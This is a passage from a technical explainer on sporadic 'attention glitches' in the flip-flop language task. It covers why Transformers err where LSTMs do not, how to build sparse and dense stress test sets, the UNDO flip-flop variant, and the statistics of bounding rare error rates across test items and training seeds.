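| Position encodings without trainable weights | no clear benefit | best of the changes that leave the data alone |
| Attention sharpening | among the strongest improvements | less help than fixed position encodings |
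| LSTM in place of the Transformer | no errors | no errors |

Different changes helped on different tails, so Liu and colleagues searched jointly over dropout, position encodings and sharpening penalties whose strength changed during training. This search produced the best Transformers trained only on FFL(0.8), but even these had glitch rates above zero. The researchers found it extremely difficult to get a Transformer that reliably beat the baseline on both tails.

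The Transformer did worse than the LSTM even though that search gave it an advantage. Trying hundreds of settings and judging them all on the same two stress sets tends to make the best one look better than it would on new strings. The LSTM needed no such search.

None of the remedies in the search let the model write down intermediate results. Repeating the stored bit after every instruction would remove the long gaps, and earlier work had already found that written steps help Transformers on long synthetic sequences. Liu and colleagues point out that repeating the bit this way amounts to carrying out the recurrent solution in the text.

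### Whether the data or the architecture is to blame

The success of the mixture suggests an objection to the experiment. A network that has hardly ever seen a long gap or a crowded string can't be expected to handle one, and most of the errors disappear once the training data covers these cases. On this view, the experiment found a defect in FFL(0.8) as a training set and provides little evidence against attention. Liu and colleagues partly agree. In their appendix they attribute attention glitches to "insufficient training data coverage", and in the main text they call the mixture's success unsurprising because the task is realizable.

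The LSTM's results are the best answer to this objection. It learned from the same distribution, with a twentieth of the strings, and made no errors on either tail. The baseline data therefore contain enough information to determine the rule, at least for a learner biased towards the right kind of solution. If one architecture needs tens of thousands of long gaps and another needs hardly any, the architectures differ, even though data can make up for most of the difference.

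The flip-flop task suits an LSTM, whose gated memory cell is already very nearly a flip-flop. The result therefore shouldn't be read as a general ranking, and LSTMs have lost to Transformers on most language tasks. Liu and colleagues note that recurrent networks may fail at much longer distances, and they do not claim that only recurrent designs can get the tails right. But if the LSTM's design gives it an advantage here, then architecture matters for storing a value until something overwrites it, which is not an unusual requirement.

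Later theory also points to the architecture. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, prove that a two-layer state space model can solve the flip-flop task at any length, even with limited numerical precision. In their construction, the first layer stores the latest instruction. The second layer replaces its stored value with the current bit if that instruction was a write, and otherwise keeps the old value. The known constructions for Transformers have no such guarantee. Sarrof and colleagues suggest that this is because the weighted sum in attention ignores order, so finding the *last* write requires attention weights that depend strongly on position. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) makes the stronger argument that soft attention cannot locate the most recent write at fixed precision.

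These results concern strings of unlimited length, so they can't fully explain errors at 512 tokens, where weights that solve the task exist. They also don't show that attention in general fails at the task. *PaTH Attention* (2025) proves that a two-layer network with a modified position encoding solves it almost perfectly up to any chosen length, if the network's numerical precision grows slowly with that length. *TRA* (2025) uses the same sparse and dense distributions to test another modified form of attention.

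Broader data coverage at this scale did not remove all the errors, which is a further problem for the data-coverage objection. Once the training data includes FFL(0.98) and FFL(0.1), the sparse and dense sets become held-out tests rather than stress tests, and the Transformer still made errors on them in 19 of 25 runs. Longer training reduced the number of bad runs, so more of it might remove the remaining errors.

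The six runs without errors are also less conclusive than they look, because the tests covered only the kinds of string that the training data covered. A string with 60 writes in its first 100 instructions and none in the next 150, for example, combines the two difficulties but in practice would never appear in any part of the mixture. A model could pass all three test sets by handling crowded strings and empty strings separately, without learning the exact rule, and such a model might answer this string incorrectly.

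With a synthetic task, a researcher can keep adding rare cases to the training data as they come to mind. This is much harder with natural text because nobody has a list of its rare cases. In the usage notes, cyrilzhang therefore defines the open problem as removing the glitches without long-tailed training data or a recurrent architecture.

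## Choosing the task and building the test sets

Before training any model, Liu and colleagues chose a task so simple that every error is informative, and they built test sets from strings that almost never appeared in the training data. These two decisions let their experiment distinguish the LSTM from the Transformers. Anyone testing a different kind of memory has to make both decisions again.

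### What the task has to offer

Every scored prediction needs a single answer that is known for certain. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a flawless model will seem to make one error per 1,000 predictions, and nobody can measure a lower error rate. The flip-flop rule prevents wrong labels.

The task also has to provide an unlimited supply of new items, because measuring rare errors takes hundreds of thousands of predictions and a model may have memorized strings it has already seen. A typical FFL(0.8) string contains about 230 random bits, most of them after ignore instructions. These bits can be filled in about 10<sup>69</sup> ways, so strings will practically never repeat.

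The task should also be easy to make harder in small steps, as the flip-flop generator's settings allow. Because instructions and values are separate symbols, a version with *n* values needs only *n* + 3 symbols. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this format, which is that the model must learn that each instruction belongs with the bit after it. In smaller experiments, they also tried merging each instruction with its bit and saw the same failures.

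The architecture must also be able to represent an exact solution, and the task should matter for larger computations. These two requirements take more work to check than the earlier ones.

### How two attention layers solve the flip-flop task

In the two-layer construction mentioned earlier, the first layer marks each w and the symbol right after it, and the second layer finds the latest mark. To produce the marks, the first layer at position *i* gives every position *j* up to and including *i* the score

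$$\frac{c}{T}\left(1.5\,w_j + j\right)$$

where *w<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if symbol *j* is a w and 0 otherwise, *T* is the length of the string and *c* is a large constant. Without the *w<sub>j</sub>* term, every position would attend to itself, because it is the latest one it can see. The bonus of 1.5 lets a w outscore the position right after it, but not the position after that. A position therefore attends to a w only if it is a w itself or directly follows one, and the layer records this as the mark *m<sub>j</sub>*. The second layer's score is then *c*(*m<sub>j</sub>* + *j*/*T*), as before.

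The table works through the string `w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r 1` at the point where the model has seen nine symbols and must predict the tenth.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | w | 0 | i | 1 | w | 1 | i | 0 | r |
| Position it attends to in layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Mark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score in layer 2, divided by *c* | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | **1.6** | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

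Position 6 wins, and it holds the correct bit, 1.

The softmax comes close to this choice only if *c* is large, so Liu and colleagues let *c* grow in proportion to *T* ln *T*. For *T* = 512, *T* ln *T* is about 3,200, and setting *c* to that value gives the winner about 99.8% of the attention. Nearly all of the rest goes to the w just before it, which carries no bit, and the feedforward step rounds the result to 0 or 1.

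*mGRADE* (Torchet, Metzner and colleagues, 2026) proves that one layer of its small gated recurrent network solves the task at any length. A short convolution gives the gate the previous symbol as well as the current one. The gate opens only when the previous symbol was a w; otherwise the stored value stays the same.

### Flip-flops as parts of larger machines

Adding two numbers by hand involves a flip-flop. Working from right to left, a pair of digits that sums to 10 or more sets the carry to 1, and a pair that sums to 8 or less sets it to 0. A pair that sums to 9 passes on the carry it receives. In 4,726 + 5,278, the last pair acts as a write instruction that sets the carry to 1, and the other three pairs, which each sum to 9, act as ignore instructions. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last digits of the two numbers. Liu and colleagues use long additions of this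 kind as their opening example of language models making sporadic errors. They also point to program code and to texts with irrelevant passages, where a reader has to remember a fact while skipping other material.

The Krohn–Rhodes theorem, mentioned earlier, makes the idea of a component exact. It concerns finite-state machines, also called finite automata, in which every input string *x* sends each state to some state. An automaton is *group-free* if, for every string *x*, there is a number *n* such that

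$$x^{n} \text{ and } x^{n+1} \text{ have the same effect on every state}$$

where *x<sup>n</sup>* is the string repeated *n* times. In other words, repeating an input eventually stops making a difference. A flip-flop satisfies this with *n* = 1, since writing a 0 twice is the same as writing it once. A parity counter, which flips its state at every 1, does not satisfy it for any *n*.

Automata form a cascade when they stand in a row and each one sees the input and the states of those before it, with nothing flowing back. A simple burglar alarm, for example, is a cascade of two flip-flops:

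| Input | Flip-flop A: is the system armed? | Flip-flop B: is the siren on? |
|---|---|---|
| arm | write 1 | ignore |
| door opens | ignore | write 1 if A holds 1, otherwise ignore |
| reset | write 0 | write 0 |

As *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata* (2020) summarizes the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, every finite automaton can be imitated by a cascade of two kinds of parts: banks of flip-flops, and automata whose inputs only permute the states. Flip-flops are enough if the automaton is group-free.

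From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that robustly learning flip-flops is enough for a wide class of algorithmic abilities. That is true of what networks can represent, but much less clear for what they learn. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) use the theorem to construct Transformers that imitate any automaton built from flip-flops and modular counters. In their general construction, the depth grows slightly faster than the square of the number of states, and the width grows exponentially. They note that the theorem doesn't give a practical way to find the parts, so training still has to find both the flip-flops and the connections between them.

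Transformers don't have to use the cascade, either. For an automaton that moves left and right along a row of *n* cells with a wall at each end, Liu and colleagues (2022) found a two-layer solution, however large *n* is. The theorem is a good reason to care about flip-flops, but a low glitch rate on them does not guarantee a low error rate on everything that can be built from them.

It is safer to generalize from failure on the flip-flop task than from success. Any automaton that can overwrite its state, so that two different histories lead to the same state, must perform the kind of operation that a flip-flop isolates. A network that can't do this reliably will have trouble with all such automata.

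### What other tasks isolate

The flip-flop task tests whether a model can keep a value and later overwrite it. It doesn't test how many values the model can hold at once or whether it can undo a change. Other synthetic tasks isolate these abilities.

| Task | What the model has to do | What it isolates | Limits on what architectures can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Say whether the number of 1s so far is odd | A state that any input can reverse | Out of reach for Mamba over arbitrary lengths in ordinary arithmetic |
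| Permutation tracking | Follow five objects through a series of swaps | Reversible changes whose order matters | Probably out of reach for Transformers of fixed depth over arbitrary lengths |
| Associative recall | Read pairs of keys and values, then return the value for a given key | Lookup by content among many items | A state of fixed size holds a limited number of pairs |
| Copying | Repeat a string | Capacity and order | A state of fixed size holds a limited string |
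| Nested brackets | Match each closing bracket to the one it closes | Memory in which the last item in is the first out | Exact solutions exist for Transformers and recurrent networks if the depth of nesting is limited |

Some tasks combine these demands. In selective copying, the model must repeat certain symbols in order and skip the distractors between them, with no instruction marking which symbols matter. Torchet and colleagues' network reached 87.1% on one version, far below its 99.6% on flip-flop reads. Counting is a popular task for large language models because testers can check every short input.

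The last column of the table matters because a glitch is, by definition, an error on a task that the architecture can represent. If no setting of the weights solves the task, a new seed or more data might change the number of errors, but training can't remove them all. The error rate then helps locate the architecture's limits, but it doesn't measure how reliably training finds a solution.

Torchet and colleagues report both kinds of result side by side. On the sparse flip-flop set, their gated network answered 99.6% of reads correctly, a state space model that applies the same update to every symbol answered 88.5%, and a purely convolutional network answered 60.6%. Only the gated network has been proved able to solve the task, so only its 0.4% error rate is clearly a glitch rate. The state space model cannot choose what to store, and the convolutional network sees only a fixed window of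 past symbols, so their errors may instead reflect an inability to solve the task.

Whether a task is realizable also depends on the string length and the arithmetic. For permutation tracking, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove that no Transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can handle all lengths, unless two circuit classes that theorists believe to be different are the same. But a depth that grows with the logarithm of the length is enough, and shallow Transformers learned the task for strings of 100 symbols.

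Whether a model can compute parity can depend on its number format. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) analyses state space models whose update multiplies each number in the state by a non-negative factor, as Mamba's does. These models cannot count modulo 2 or any other even number with floating-point numbers, the usual format in neural networks, but the same architecture can with unsigned integers that wrap around when they overflow. A report on a model's parity errors therefore needs to state the number format so that readers can judge whether the errors are glitches.

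Even on a realizable task, an error is a glitch only if the model otherwise gets the task right. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether strings of up to 40 symbols obey a rule, then tested them on strings of up to 500. On parity, their Transformers averaged 56% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. These models had failed to learn a rule that works at those lengths, so their errors were not sporadic glitches.

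### Shifting the generator towards each tail

The simplest way to build a stress set is to keep the generator and change its parameters. Fewer writes make long gaps common, and more writes make crowded strings common. The rule stays the same, so every answer is still certain, and exactly how unusual the new strings are can be calculated from the probabilities.

FFL(*p*) makes the write and read probabilities equal, but they don't have to be. For any *p*, about half of the reads in FFL(*p*) follow another read with no write in between, so a model can answer them by copying the earlier answer. A tester can prevent this by setting the read probability to zero, which leaves only the read at the end of the string, but then each string provides only one scored prediction.

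A model's error rate on a stress set for one tail is a poor guide to its error rate on the other. A model that used only the last 50 instructions would do badly on sparse strings and almost perfectly on dense ones. A model that blended the bits of several recent writes could do well on sparse strings, which have few competing writes, and badly on dense ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, longer training moved the two error rates in opposite directions. Torchet and colleagues tested their network only on sparse strings, so their 99.6% result doesn't show how well it handles dense ones.

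Other tasks also have rare, hard cases. When a model has to decide whether a string obeys a rule, most random strings break the rule too obviously to be good tests. Butoi and colleagues therefore made half of their rule-breaking strings by changing a few symbols in valid ones. They then measured how many edits separated each string from the nearest valid one. On two of their tasks, including one with nested brackets, the Transformer did worst on strings that were only one or two edits away, even though its training data included many such strings. A test set of purely random strings would not have revealed this weakness.

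Changing a generator's parameters covers only the kinds of rare input that someone has thought of. To test strings that are crowded at the start and empty afterwards, for example, someone has to build a generator whose probabilities change partway through. Automated searches can look for rare failures that nobody has predicted.

Once a model has made errors on a stress set, it helps to group the reads by dependency length and calculate an error rate for each group. An error rate that climbs steadily with dependency length suggests a different fault from one that is the same at every length. These rates also make it possible to estimate how often the model would fail on ordinary strings.

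### From a stress rate to a training-distribution rate

A stress rate answers the question of how often a model fails on unusual strings. To find out how often it fails on the training distribution, one has to undo the change in frequencies. If *e<sub>k</sub>* is the error rate that the model showed on group *k* of the stress set, the familiar weighted sum gives the estimate

$$\varepsilon_{\text{train}} \approx \sum_k P_{\text{train}}(k)\, e_k$$

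where *P*<sub>train</sub>(*k*) is the share of reads in group *k* under the training distribution. Equivalently, each read in the stress set gets the weight *P*<sub>train</sub>(*k*)/*P*<sub>stress</sub>(*k*).

The table below applies this to the sparse set. The shares follow from the definition of FFL(*p*), and the error rates are for a hypothetical model that makes more errors as the gap grows.

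| Dependency length | Share of reads in FFL(0.8) | Share of reads in FFL(0.98) | Error rate of the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 66% | 12% | 0 |
| 10–49 | 33% | 36% | 0 |
| 50–99 | 0.42% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 100–149 | 1.6 in 100,000 | 14% | 1% |
| 150–199 | 5.9 in 100 million | 6.9% | 3% |
| 200 or more | 1.7 in 10 billion | 5.8% | 10% |

This model's glitch rate is 0.95% on the sparse set and 4.3 in a million on the training distribution. On the sparse set, reads with gaps of 200 or more account for over 60% of the errors, and those with gaps of 50 to 99 for less than 3%. On the training distribution, gaps of 50 to 99 account for 96% of the errors, and gaps of 200 or more for almost none. Someone estimating the training-distribution rate should therefore measure moderate gaps most carefully and group gaps into narrow ranges, because the mix of lengths within a wide range also differs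 between the two distributions.

The zeros in the first two rows also don't rule out rare errors at short gaps. A sparse set of 100,000 strings has only about 43,000 reads with a gap under 10, so a model that failed on one in 100,000 such reads would probably show no errors there. It is better to check short gaps on ordinary strings, because two thirds of their reads have gaps under 10. On those strings, the same failure rate would alone add 6.6 errors per million reads, more than the whole estimate.

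### Why whole-string weights fail

Grouping relies on the assumption that reads with the same gap are equally difficult in both distributions. A standard method called importance sampling avoids this assumption by giving each whole string *x* the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{train}}(x)}{P_{\text{stress}}(x)} = \left(\frac{0.8}{0.98}\right)^{n_i}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.01}\right)^{254-n_i}$$

where *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of ignores among the 254 instructions that vary. The average of *w*(*x*) times the number of wrong reads then estimates the wrong reads per training string, and dividing by 26.4 gives the glitch rate. In theory the result is correct on average, whatever causes the errors.

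In practice it is useless here. A typical sparse string has about 249 ignores and 5 other instructions, which gives it a weight of

$$0.816^{249} \times 10^{5} \approx 10^{-17}$$

The weights have to average 1 over all possible strings, so nearly all the weight belongs to strings that look like training strings, with about 51 writes and reads. The sparse generator would have to produce something like 10<sup>33</sup> strings to get one of these. In a set of 100,000 strings, the one with the most writes and reads would probably have 17 or 18, and a weight of at most about 0.002. The estimate would therefore be close to zero even for a model that got every read wrong. For the dense set, a typical string has a weight of around 10<sup>−126</sup>.

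Grouping by dependency length keeps the weights small, and none in the table above exceeds 6. But it works only if the gap explains the errors. A read with a gap of 60 usually follows far more writes in a training string than in a sparse string. If those extra writes cause errors, the sparse set will understate the model's error rate on ordinary strings.

One check is to calculate the error rate for each gap on two stress sets, such as FFL(0.95) and FFL(0.98), and see whether the rates agree. The dense set fails a simpler check. Nearly all of its reads have gaps under 10, as do two thirds of the reads in the training distribution. If the gap determined the error rate, a model with a glitch rate of 0.1% on dense strings would make about 18 errors on the held-out set of 26,508 reads. A model with that dense rate and no held-out errors must be failing because of something else, perhaps the number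 of earlier writes. For such a model, it is best to report the dense rate without converting it.

### The UNDO flip-flop

*The UNDO Flip-Flop* (Zhou, 2026) changes both the task and the test set, and its results illustrate what can go wrong with each choice. The new task adds an undo instruction that cancels the most recent write and restores the value before it, so the model has to remember a stack of values instead of one. A write puts a bit on top of the stack, an undo removes the top bit, and a read requires the model to output the bit now on top.

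| Instruction | write 1 | write 0 | ignore | write 1 | undo | ignore | read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack afterwards | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | answer: 0 |

Zhou trained small versions of Mamba-2 on strings of up to 50 tokens. The generator produced 80% ignores, 10% reads, 5% writes and 5% undos, with an undo possible only if the stack held at least two bits. One test used new strings of the same lengths and another used strings of 51 to 100 tokens. Scoring was by exact match, so a string with one wrong read counted as wrong.

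| Task and model | Up to 50 tokens | 51 to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard flip-flop, one layer | 100% | 96.25% |
| Standard flip-flop, two layers | 100% | 99.05% |
| UNDO flip-flop, one layer | 95.95% | 79.10% |
| UNDO flip-flop, two layers | 98.55% | 87.35% |

The drop on longer strings is hard to interpret because those strings combine unfamiliar lengths with deeper stacks. Zhou therefore added a pressure test that stayed within 50 tokens. Each string began with 11 writes, continued with 10 undos in a row, and ended with ignores and a single read. The right answer was always the first bit written. The two-layer model scored 41.10%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

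Zhou suggests that the model uses a shortcut at an undo, inverting the current bit instead of retrieving the previous one. The two methods give the same result whenever the last two writes stored different bits. Few training strings contained several undos in a row, so the shortcut would have caused few errors in training. To test for this shortcut, Zhou altered parts of 552 strings that the model had answered correctly. In 38% of them, the answer was sensitive to a bit that an undo had already removed. Only 2% showed a loss of the older bits, which suggests that the model stores the history but often does not retrieve it.

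The evidence supports the shortcut but is incomplete. Ten inversions cancel out, so a model that only inverted would answer the pressure test with the last bit written. If the bits are random, that matches the first bit half the time, which gives 50%, not 41%. A clearer test would write the same bit several times and then undo once. The correct answer would still be that bit, and a model that inverts would get every string wrong.

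Whether these errors count as glitches is also uncertain. A theorem by Sarrof and colleagues implies that two-layer state space models can handle stacks of limited depth. But in Mamba-2, all the numbers in one head's state fade at the same rate, and Zhou treats the theorem's extension to this design as a working hypothesis. If it does not extend to Mamba-2, the model could not have learned the exact rule. The networks were also very small, with vectors of width 16, and Zhou trained each with a single seed and did not test a Transformer. The study is more convincing as a demonstration of test design, because one well-chosen pattern exposed a failure in a model that scored 98.55% on ordinary strings, without making the strings any longer.

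### Rare, longer and impossible strings

Stress sets in general are open to the objection that a model can't be expected to handle inputs it has hardly ever seen. The objection is stronger for some kinds of strings than for others.

A test of errors should exclude strings that are impossible under the rule, such as one that begins with a read, because that read has no correct answer.

Strings longer than any in the training data have correct answers, but the training distribution gives them zero probability. Butoi and colleagues point out that any finite set of training strings is compatible with infinitely many ways of continuing to longer ones. A model that gives wrong answers on longer strings therefore has not contradicted its training data. Tests on longer strings are common and worthwhile. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026), for example, trains models to track changes described in ordinary language,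 using texts with up to 6 changes, and then tests them on texts with up to 26. But a model may fail such a test because it handles unfamiliar positions badly or because it learned an inexact rule, and the test can't show which.

The strings in the sparse and dense sets, by contrast, are all possible under the training distribution. A model that gets any of them wrong has not fully solved the task it was trained on, even if the errors are too rare to affect its held-out accuracy.

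The objection still has some force, because for a learner, an extremely improbable string is hardly different from an impossible one. Under the UNDO study's training generator, the 10 extra writes and 10 undos of the pressure test have a probability of about 10<sup>−26</sup>. No training run would contain a typical dense flip-flop string, or a whole string as empty as a typical sparse one, though a baseline run does include some long gaps.

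The LSTM's success on both stress sets remains the better defence, but a tester can also address the objection by adding a milder set, FFL(0.9). Its strings have about half as many writes and reads as FFL(0.8) strings, and a baseline training run would contain one or two strings with as few as a typical FFL(0.9) string. Reads with a gap of 100 or more are still nearly 120 times as common in FFL(0.9) as in the training distribution. If a model makes errors on this set, it is hard to blame them on strings unlike anything in its training data.

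## How many test items and training runs are needed

A measured glitch rate depends on chance in two ways. The test set is a random sample of strings, so it may contain unusually many or few that the model gets wrong. The trained model also depends on its random seed. Using more test items gives a more precise rate for one model, but researchers have to train more models to learn how much the rate varies between models from the same recipe.

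### The rule of three

Suppose a model with a true glitch rate *ε* answers *n* independent reads. The chance that it gets them all right is (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the model does get them all right, one can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of *ε* that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05, \qquad \varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

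This approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact form and use it to calculate how many patients a trial needs to rule out a given risk.

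On the flip-flop task, a model that makes no errors in the 26,508 held-out reads could still have a glitch rate of up to 1.1 in 10,000. If it makes no errors in the 353,875 sparse reads, the limit falls to 8.5 in a million. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million reads without an error. Getting that many reads takes about 850,000 sparse strings, 113,000 ordinary ones or 26,000 dense ones.

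The result is an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. A model that never errs gets the same 3/*n* as one that sometimes errs but happened not to during the test. Drug regulators prescribe the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make such effects look more frequent than they are.

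A model also needs a true error rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. At a rate of one in 2 million, it would get through 3 million reads without an error only 22% of the time, compared with 74% at one in 10 million.

### Intervals when there are a few errors

If the model makes *x* errors, the Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning in both directions. Its upper end is the rate at which *x* or fewer errors would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which *x* or more would have that probability:

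$$P(X \le x \mid \varepsilon_{\text{high}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \ge x \mid \varepsilon_{\text{low}}) = 0.025$$

Here *X* is the number of errors in *n* independent reads. The interval is exact, meaning it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any *n*. With no errors, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 3.7/*n*. This is slightly higher than 3/*n* because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% on each side.

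| Errors in 353,875 sparse reads | Measured rate per million | 95% interval per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 10.4 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.07 to 15.7 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 to 52 |
| 100 | 283 | 230 to 344 |

A more familiar interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat\varepsilon(1-\hat\varepsilon)/n}$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language model tests, which usually have error rates of many per cent. It fails for rare errors because with no observed errors it has zero width, as if the model were certainly perfect, and with three it extends below zero.

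Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticize the formula for this reason in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulations with 100 questions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They consider the formula adequate for tests with thousands of questions, but that threshold is misleading for rare errors, because precision depends on the number of errors. A test with 353,875 reads and three errors is still a small sample. Measuring an error rate to within about 20% requires about 100 errors. For a rate of one in a million, that means about 100 million reads, so researchers use other methods for rates that low.

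Bowyer and colleagues prefer two alternatives to Clopper–Pearson, which they find wider than necessary. One is the Wilson interval, an improved version of the normal formula, and the other is a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely before seeing the data. When there are no errors in a large number *n* of reads, all three upper limits lie between 3.6/*n* and 3.9/*n*, so the choice hardly matters. The choice matters more when counting training runs, because there are far fewer of them.

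### Reads in one string are not independent

All of these calculations assume that reads are independent, but reads in the same string share most of their history. A model that fails to find a particular write may get several reads of that write wrong, and a crowded string may cause errors throughout. The strings themselves are independent, so it is more cautious to count strings instead of reads.

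| Test set, if a model makes no errors | Strings | Limit on the glitch rate if reads are independent | Limit on the share of strings with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 1,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Sparse | 100,000 | 8.5 in a million | 3 in 100,000 |
| Dense | 3,000 | 8.7 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column also gives the approximate limit on the glitch rate in the worst case, where a model that fails on a string gets every read in it wrong. The two limits differ by a factor of 3.5 for sparse strings and 115 for dense strings. Each dense string supplies many reads, but a dense set provides much weaker evidence than its number of reads suggests.

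The truth probably lies between the two limits. If each faulty string contains *m* errors on average, the limit on the glitch rate is 3*m*/*n*. A write that is read at all before the next write is read about twice on average, so a model that got every read of a lost write wrong would have an *m* of about two. But the correct bit follows each read in the string, which gives the model a chance to recover. A run with a perfect score has no errors from which to measure *m*, so the best substitute is the average from other runs of the same architecture that did make errors.

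When there are enough errors, a clustered standard error takes care of the problem. Miller's version, rewritten for the flip-flop task, is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(e_c - r_c\,\hat\varepsilon\right)^2}$$

where string *c* has *r<sub>c</sub>* reads and *e<sub>c</sub>* errors, *n* is the total number of reads and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the measured glitch rate. Thirty errors in thirty different sparse strings give a standard error of about 15 per million. If the same thirty errors fall in ten strings, three in each, the standard error rises to 27 per million.

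On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. He recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Another standard method is to resample whole clusters at random and measure how much the result varies, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with groups of paraphrased questions. Both methods need a fair number of strings with errors. If there are only a few, it is safer to calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of strings that contain an error.

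### How many perfect runs are convincing

The same formulas apply to training runs. If all *R* runs pass a test without an error, we can be 95% confident that the true share of runs that pass is at least 0.05<sup>1/*R*</sup>.

| Runs without an error | True share of such runs, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | at least 5% |
| 4 of 4 | at least 47% |
| 25 of 25 | at least 89% |
| 100 of 100 | at least 97% |
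| 6 of 25 | 9% to 45% |

The 100 perfect LSTM runs are therefore strong evidence that the recipe almost always works. Four perfect runs out of four would not be, since a recipe that fails half the time produces that result once in 16 attempts. Showing that at least 95% of runs pass takes 59 perfect runs, and showing that at least 99% pass takes 299. The last row of the table covers the Transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on the mixture with rare strings. The Wilson interval for the same result is 11% to 43%, which is only slightly narrower.

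A "perfect" run is one that made no errors on a particular test, so the share of perfect runs cannot rise if the test gets longer. Pooling the reads from all runs gives a valid limit on the recipe's average glitch rate only if future runs will be like the ones tested. The 100 LSTM runs answered about 35 million sparse reads without an error, and the rule of three would turn this into a limit of 8.5 in 100 million. But up to 3% of runs could still be bad, and if those runs guessed at random, the recipe's average glitch rate would be 1.5%.

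Adding test items without adding runs makes this mistake worse, because the calculated interval shrinks while the differences between runs stay the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows a similar effect when one language model grades another. The usual 95% intervals ignore variation from the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions, so they contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

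### Describing runs that differ by orders of magnitude

Researchers usually summarize several runs by their mean and standard deviation. Neither works well if a few runs make most of the errors. Suppose 25 runs of an imaginary architecture turn out as follows:

| Number of runs | Glitch rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 |

The mean is 0.42%, which is more than 400 times the median and four times the rate of the second-worst run. A single run accounts for 94% of it, and without that run the mean would be 0.026%. The standard deviation is 2.0%, so the range "0.42% ± 2.0%" would include negative error rates, which are impossible.

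Reports are more informative if they give the share of runs without errors (24%), the median (1 in 100,000), a high quantile such as the 90th percentile (1 in 1,000) and the worst run (1 in 10). Quantiles also have confidence intervals that do not depend on the shape of the distribution. With 25 runs, for example, the interval from the 8th to the 18th smallest value contains the true median about 96% of the time.

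A plot of error rates should use a logarithmic scale, with error-free runs shown separately because zero has no logarithm. Liu and colleagues plot their runs this way, marking the lowest rate, the 25th percentile and the highest rate. But the highest rates are not directly comparable between the baseline, which has 500 runs, and most variants, which have 25. If 1% of runs are disastrous, a set of 500 will almost certainly include one, while a set of 25 has only a 22% chance of including one. A variant could therefore appear to fix the worst failures even if it changed nothing. To compare worst runs, one should draw random subsets of 25 runs from the baseline.

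*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that averages can hide how individual runs behave. Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group, and the mean described neither. They therefore reported the share of runs above 20% accuracy separately from the mean accuracy of those runs. The equivalent for glitch rates is to report the share of error-free runs separately from the typical rate of the others.

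Advice from other fields needs some adjustment for stress tests. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied programs that learn to play Atari games. They trained each of five methods 100 times and found that the 3 to 10 runs common in that field were too few to rank the methods reliably. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. This gives a stable measure of typical performance, but it discards the worst quarter, which matters most in a stress test. Their other main suggestion, a curve showing the share of runs that exceed each threshold, suits glitch rates better.

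### Data seeds and initialization seeds

Each run in the main set of replicates should use a new data seed and a new initialization seed, because the aim is to capture all the variation between runs. If the two seeds are recorded separately, a bad run can be repeated with only one of them changed. Agarwal and colleagues caution that even identical seeds may not reproduce a run exactly, because some GPU computations vary slightly between executions.

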